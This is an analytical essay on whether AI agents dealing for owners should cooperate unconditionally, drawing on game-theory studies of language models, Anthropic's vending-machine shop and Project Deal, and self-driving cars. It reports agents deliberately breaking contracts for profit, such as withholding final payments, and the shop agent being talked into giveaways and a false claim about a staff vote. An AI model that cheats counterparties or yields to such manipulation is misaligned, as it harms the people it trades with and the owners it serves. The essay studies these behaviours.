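Some older chat models came fairly close to the always-cooperating machine. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reported tournaments in which 24 players met in repeated games and the types that scored well gained copies. In one tournament, each round had a 25% chance of being followed by another. With the payoffs used (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that chance is at least 50%.

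GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third of the five phases. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 2% of the time and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. When games had only a 10% chance of ending each round, cooperating helped GPT-4o mini, and it gained a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so luck may explain the smaller changes, but it probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o mini died out.

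Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026) tested 25 of them on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game only once.

The last round is the most revealing because nobody can retaliate after it. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of games through the ninth round and in none in the tenth. Even Opus 4.6 was far from cooperating with everyone, although some of its opponents were programs that always defected.

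Affonso also found that a company's newer models can behave very differently from its older ones. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's small models GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between older and newer Google Flash models. A business that upgrades its agents may change how they treat others without intending to.

Instructions matter at least as much. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played one-shot social dilemmas and were told to maximise their own points. Five of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, nearly always defected. The sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

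GPT-4o was the exploited cooperator. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, it averaged −0.13, while the other five models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14. Since those five rarely cooperated with anyone, most of what they earned above zero must have come from GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever model earned more. GPT-4o disappeared, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

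Recent models also exploit partners in settings closer to business. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol carried out catering contracts over 11 simulated weeks, with instructions to maximise their own payoff. Their partner was a program that kept to the contract until the other side broke it. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. This earned it 6% more than keeping to the contract would have. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6-Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%.

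Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not make these breaches rarer, so difficulty does not explain them. A preliminary analysis of the agents' written reasoning classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'.

The same agents were quick to protect themselves. When a partner broke the contract from the start, they broke it too in at least 89% of games. Claude Opus 5 was the slowest to respond as a supplier, losing about 20 units before it stopped supplying. Honest suppliers with honest customers made about 49 units in the same game.

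Strategies that language models write in advance are similarly conditional. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the cooperative strategies that Claude 4.6 wrote cooperated 99% of the time with one another and 30% of the time with aggressive strategies, which cooperated with them at the same rate. Strategies by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini also matched their aggressive opponents' cooperation rates, at 63% and 3% respectively. Tit-for-tat would produce this pattern.

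Persistent defectors lower cooperation in groups of AI agents, but it is hard to tell how much the other agents change their behaviour. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports that adding defectors to a five-round prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation from 95% to 83% among GPT-5.5 agents and from 78% to 65% among GLM-4.7 agents. Those rates include the defectors' own moves, so if defectors made up 13% of the agents, the GPT-5.5 rate would fall that far even if no other agent changed its behaviour.

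An always-cooperating agent would thus meet many agents that take what it offers, at least when their owners tell them to maximise profit.

### A shopkeeper that pleases the wrong party

An agent that deals with others on someone's behalf should be helpful to its user or owner. Whether it should also cooperate with the people and agents on the other side of a deal is a separate question, because its owner bears the loss when it gives something away. Training can blur this distinction, since a model that has learned to please whoever is writing to it will tend to please the other side as well.

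This is probably what happened in Anthropic's shop. Under its instructions, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The customers wrote to it much as a user would, and it gave in to them.

The shop also lacks what makes generosity attractive in the donation game, where the recipient gains more than the giver loses. A one-dollar discount costs the shop a dollar and saves the customer a dollar, so b equals c and the discount creates no value. Selling metal cubes below cost may even have destroyed value, if some buyers wanted them only at that price. Meanwhile, Claudius missed a deal that would have benefited both sides. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

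For the second phase, Anthropic tried to make the shop harder to exploit. It appointed another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

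Fixed procedures worked better. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before placing an order. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts.

Staff then looked for other ways to exploit Claudius. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for the chief executive, and Claudius announced that a member of staff had won the job itself. Others tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Anthropic also handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found their own ways to get things for free.

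In the shop, as in the evolutionary models, customers gained by exploiting the machine, and for a while nothing they did changed that. Unlike in the models, the owner changed the machine. Many of the customers were also testing the system for fun, and they eventually tired of haggling. Anthropic's figures cover profits, discounts and refunds, so they don't show whether the employees became less generous to one another.

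### Cars that always give way

Two drivers who reach a junction together are in a snowdrift game, because each would rather go first but would also rather give way than crash. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to self-driving cars than to other human drivers.

In an invented example, a driver who goes first loses no time, and one who gives way to them loses 2 seconds. If both give way, each loses 1 second on average. If neither does, each suffers a near miss as bad as a 20-second delay. Then T = 0, R = −1, S = −2 and P = −20, and the population settles where 18 in 19 drivers give way.

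If half of the cars are machines that always give way, and drivers can't tell which ones they are, the share of human drivers who push in doubles from 1 in 19 to 2 in 19. Near misses still happen in 1 in 361 meetings, so the machines make the roads no safer.

The result changes if human drivers recognise the self-driving cars. They can then push in ahead of every one and go on treating each other as before. Near misses between people stay as rare as before, and those between people and machines disappear. But passengers in the self-driving cars lose 2 seconds at every meeting with a human driver instead of about 1.

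Machines that always cooperate crowd out cooperation among people only if people treat machines and humans alike. Labelling the machines protects that cooperation but leaves the machines' users with most of the losses. If the machines are self-driving cars, those users may then switch to a company whose cars drive more aggressively.

A recognisable self-driving car could deter drivers by refusing to give way slightly more than once in 19 meetings. But this works only if drivers believe the car might not stop. A well-designed car will brake rather than hit somebody, and drivers who know this will push in anyway. The car can still take its turn promptly when it has the right of way and the road is clear, and it can record drivers who cut in and leave any penalty to the police. So it can reasonably put avoiding a collision first every time and still not always give way.

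### The case for cooperating with everyone

One argument for an agent that never changes its behaviour is that people and other agents know what to expect from it, but the same would be true of a reciprocating agent with a simple, published rule. Affonso's figures show why predictability matters, since someone who had learned how GPT-4o Mini plays would badly misjudge GPT-5 Nano.

An unconditional agent also never refuses a cooperator by mistake. This matters because current language models judge reputations poorly. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' set-ups, agents changed partners every round and could see how each new partner had behaved before. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. When agents could also see what those partners' own partners had done, the average payoff fell from 0.32 to 0.23 on the scale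 from universal defection to universal cooperation. Such agents might misjudge partners too often for discrimination to make cooperating more rewarding than defecting.

Agents that always cooperate also avoid cycles of retaliation, and they set an example wherever people are willing to copy machines.

The argument for unconditional cooperation is strongest in the stag hunt. For example, two companies' agents could each adopt a common data format. Adopting it alone wastes effort, but if both adopt it, both gain, and neither can profit by letting the other adopt it alone. An agent that always adopts the format makes it safe for others to follow. Language models may need this help, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to choose the better outcome in Tewolde and colleagues' stag hunt.

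### What selection does to generous agents

Defectors' income, crowding out and the owner's costs all count against unconditional cooperation. Results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini point to another problem. Owners can replace agents that lose money, which would remove the generous agents and the example they set. The evolutionary models leave this out because they treat the machines as permanent.

Owners will replace a losing agent only if they notice the losses, and they may not. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees. In some runs, each person's agent had an equal chance of using the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and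 $38 when Haiku was.

On average, people rated the deals equally fair whichever model made them. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Haiku was a weaker bargainer, not an unconditional cooperator, but an owner would probably find it just as hard to notice an agent being slightly too generous in each of a hundred small deals.

The evolutionary models' assumption that cooperative machines are permanent is more realistic than it seems, because generous agents may last for years and keep paying defectors where losses are small and scattered. They won't last where an owner reviews the accounts, as Anthropic did with its shop.

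### Rules in between

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) call an agent robust if it stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. Several rules meet that description, and they differ in how much they harm cooperators.

The first option is to forgive some defections. In a repeated donation game, the limit on the forgiveness rate is 1 − c/(δb), where δ is the chance of another round. A deployed agent would have to calculate this limit for each deal. With δ = 0.9, it can forgive up to 89% of defections when help is worth ten times its cost and 44% when it is worth twice its cost. If help is worth only what it costs, as with the shop's discounts, the limit is below zero and no amount of forgiveness is safe. The rule also fails at the end of a relationship. GPT-5.6-Sol's customers withheld their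 last payment, when the supplier could no longer withhold anything in return.

Alternatively, an agent could limit how much any one party can take by helping until its partner has defected on it m times, then stopping for good. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a partner who always defects gets a total payoff of 30(1 − 0.9^m), while one who always cooperates gets 20. Constant defection therefore yields less than constant cooperation as long as m is 10 or less, so the limit can be generous.

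Partners would still use up most of the allowance, since defections below the cap go unpunished. If m is 3, a partner who defects twice and then cooperates earns 21.9 instead of 20. The owner can at least calculate the loss in advance and spread it over many partners, but the cap does not protect the owner if a partner can return under a new name. The cap also has to cover everything a partner receives, because in the shop, refunds and credits grew while discounts shrank.

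Splitting a contract's price into more instalments has the same effect. With ten equal payments, a customer who skips the last one keeps a tenth of the price. Asking for the final payment before the final delivery only shifts the temptation to cheat from the customer to the supplier.

The agent could instead make its help depend on conduct it has verified. For example, collecting payment before ordering made Claudius harder to cheat. This approach fails when the agent accepts somebody's word as evidence, as happened with the false vote. The program that Sajja and colleagues used as an honest partner relied only on payments and deliveries it could observe, and as a supplier it lost nothing to customers who never paid.

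An agent can verify only what has already happened, so a stranger it will deal with only once remains a problem. It can refuse the deal or require a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. If both players sign a contract under which anyone who defects on a cooperator pays that cooperator more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does, so the agent no longer needs to predict its partner's behavior or judge their character.

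Contracts raised the average payoff more than any other remedy Tewolde and colleagues tested, to 0.80. The average was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly and 0.70 when players could hand their decisions to a mediator they had voted for. The agents wrote the contracts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous in them. The test assumed that every contract would take effect automatically. Real companies would need someone to enforce their contracts, which may cost more than a small deal is worth.

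Bots that decline to take part can help cooperation on networks. Fu and colleagues derived how many bots it takes for cooperators to outnumber defectors in the long run when everyone has the same number of neighbours, people copy only other people, and earnings have a weak effect on whom they copy. Suppose each person has four neighbours, and cooperators give up 1 for each neighbour to whom they give 3. Without bots, defectors outnumber cooperators in the long run. Cooperators become the majority among people once bots that reciprocate make up 11% of the network, or once neutral bots, which neither give nor take, make up 33%. Neutral bots help because they separate cooperators from defectors.

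Fu and colleagues' formula also covers bots that always cooperate, which give a cooperator b − c and a defector b. With those payoffs, the terms that depend on the number of bots cancel, so cooperators win only if b/c is greater than k, as they would without bots. This holds only if people don't copy the bots. Too many reciprocating or neutral bots can also reduce cooperation. In simulations with b/c = 3.5, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network and declined beyond that because the bots kept cooperators from clustering.

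### What instructions can change

An owner who wants an agent to keep its word without letting others exploit it can try telling it to do that. Sajja and colleagues told agents not to break a contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again. Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% of games. When the agents were customers, their payoffs fell towards those of the honest program, as one would expect. But as suppliers they earned substantially less than the honest program, so the instructions did more than remove the profit from cheating.

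Owners who compete on profit therefore have a reason to leave such instructions out. Sajja and colleagues conclude that trustworthy trade between agents will need real incentives from institutions. Agents that retaliate or insist on contracts supply some of those incentives themselves, which favours them over agents that always cooperate.

In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't sell more items or pay less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of the difference came from higher asking prices.

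### Which policy suits which conditions

The table combines these cases with the results of the evolutionary models. "People" means anyone the agent deals with, including other agents that can change their behaviour.

| Condition | Policy it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Always cooperate | Nobody gains by exploiting the agent, and it makes cooperating safer for others |
| Snowdrift game, people can't recognise machines | Cooperate slightly less often than people do | Always cooperating crowds out people's own cooperation |
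| Help worth only what it costs (b = c) | Give only what the owner has decided to give | There is no shared gain to protect |
| Single meeting, partner's conduct unknown | Require a contract, or decline if the stakes are high | Nothing else makes defecting costly |
| Single meeting, partner's conduct reliably known | Cooperate only with cooperators | Defectors lose income, provided the error rate stays below (1 − c/b)/2 |
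| Repeated meetings | Cooperate first, then retaliate, forgiving less than 1 − c/(δb) | Partners have a future to lose |
| People respond weakly to earnings and copy machines | Always cooperate | The example outweighs the subsidy |
| People respond strongly to earnings | Cooperate only with cooperators | People ignore examples that earn less |
| Few machines, single meetings, people respond to earnings | Whatever the owner can afford | Neither policy changes which choice pays better |
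| Many machines, repeated meetings | Reciprocate | Too many unconditional cooperators make defecting pay even among people who retaliate |

These conditions can conflict. The weak-response row is the hardest to act on, because an owner can't easily measure how strongly customers respond to one another's earnings or whether they would copy a machine. But the owner usually knows whether the same customers will return and whether anyone can profit by exploiting the agent.

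A reasonable policy for most commercial agents is to cooperate first, then respond to what the other side verifiably does, with a limit on losses to any one party. The limit matters most for agents that serve many people, since one customer who finds a weakness can tell the others. Unconditional cooperation suits narrower duties, such as keeping to a shared standard or avoiding a crash, where others gain little by exploiting the agent or where refusing to cooperate would do far more harm than being exploited.
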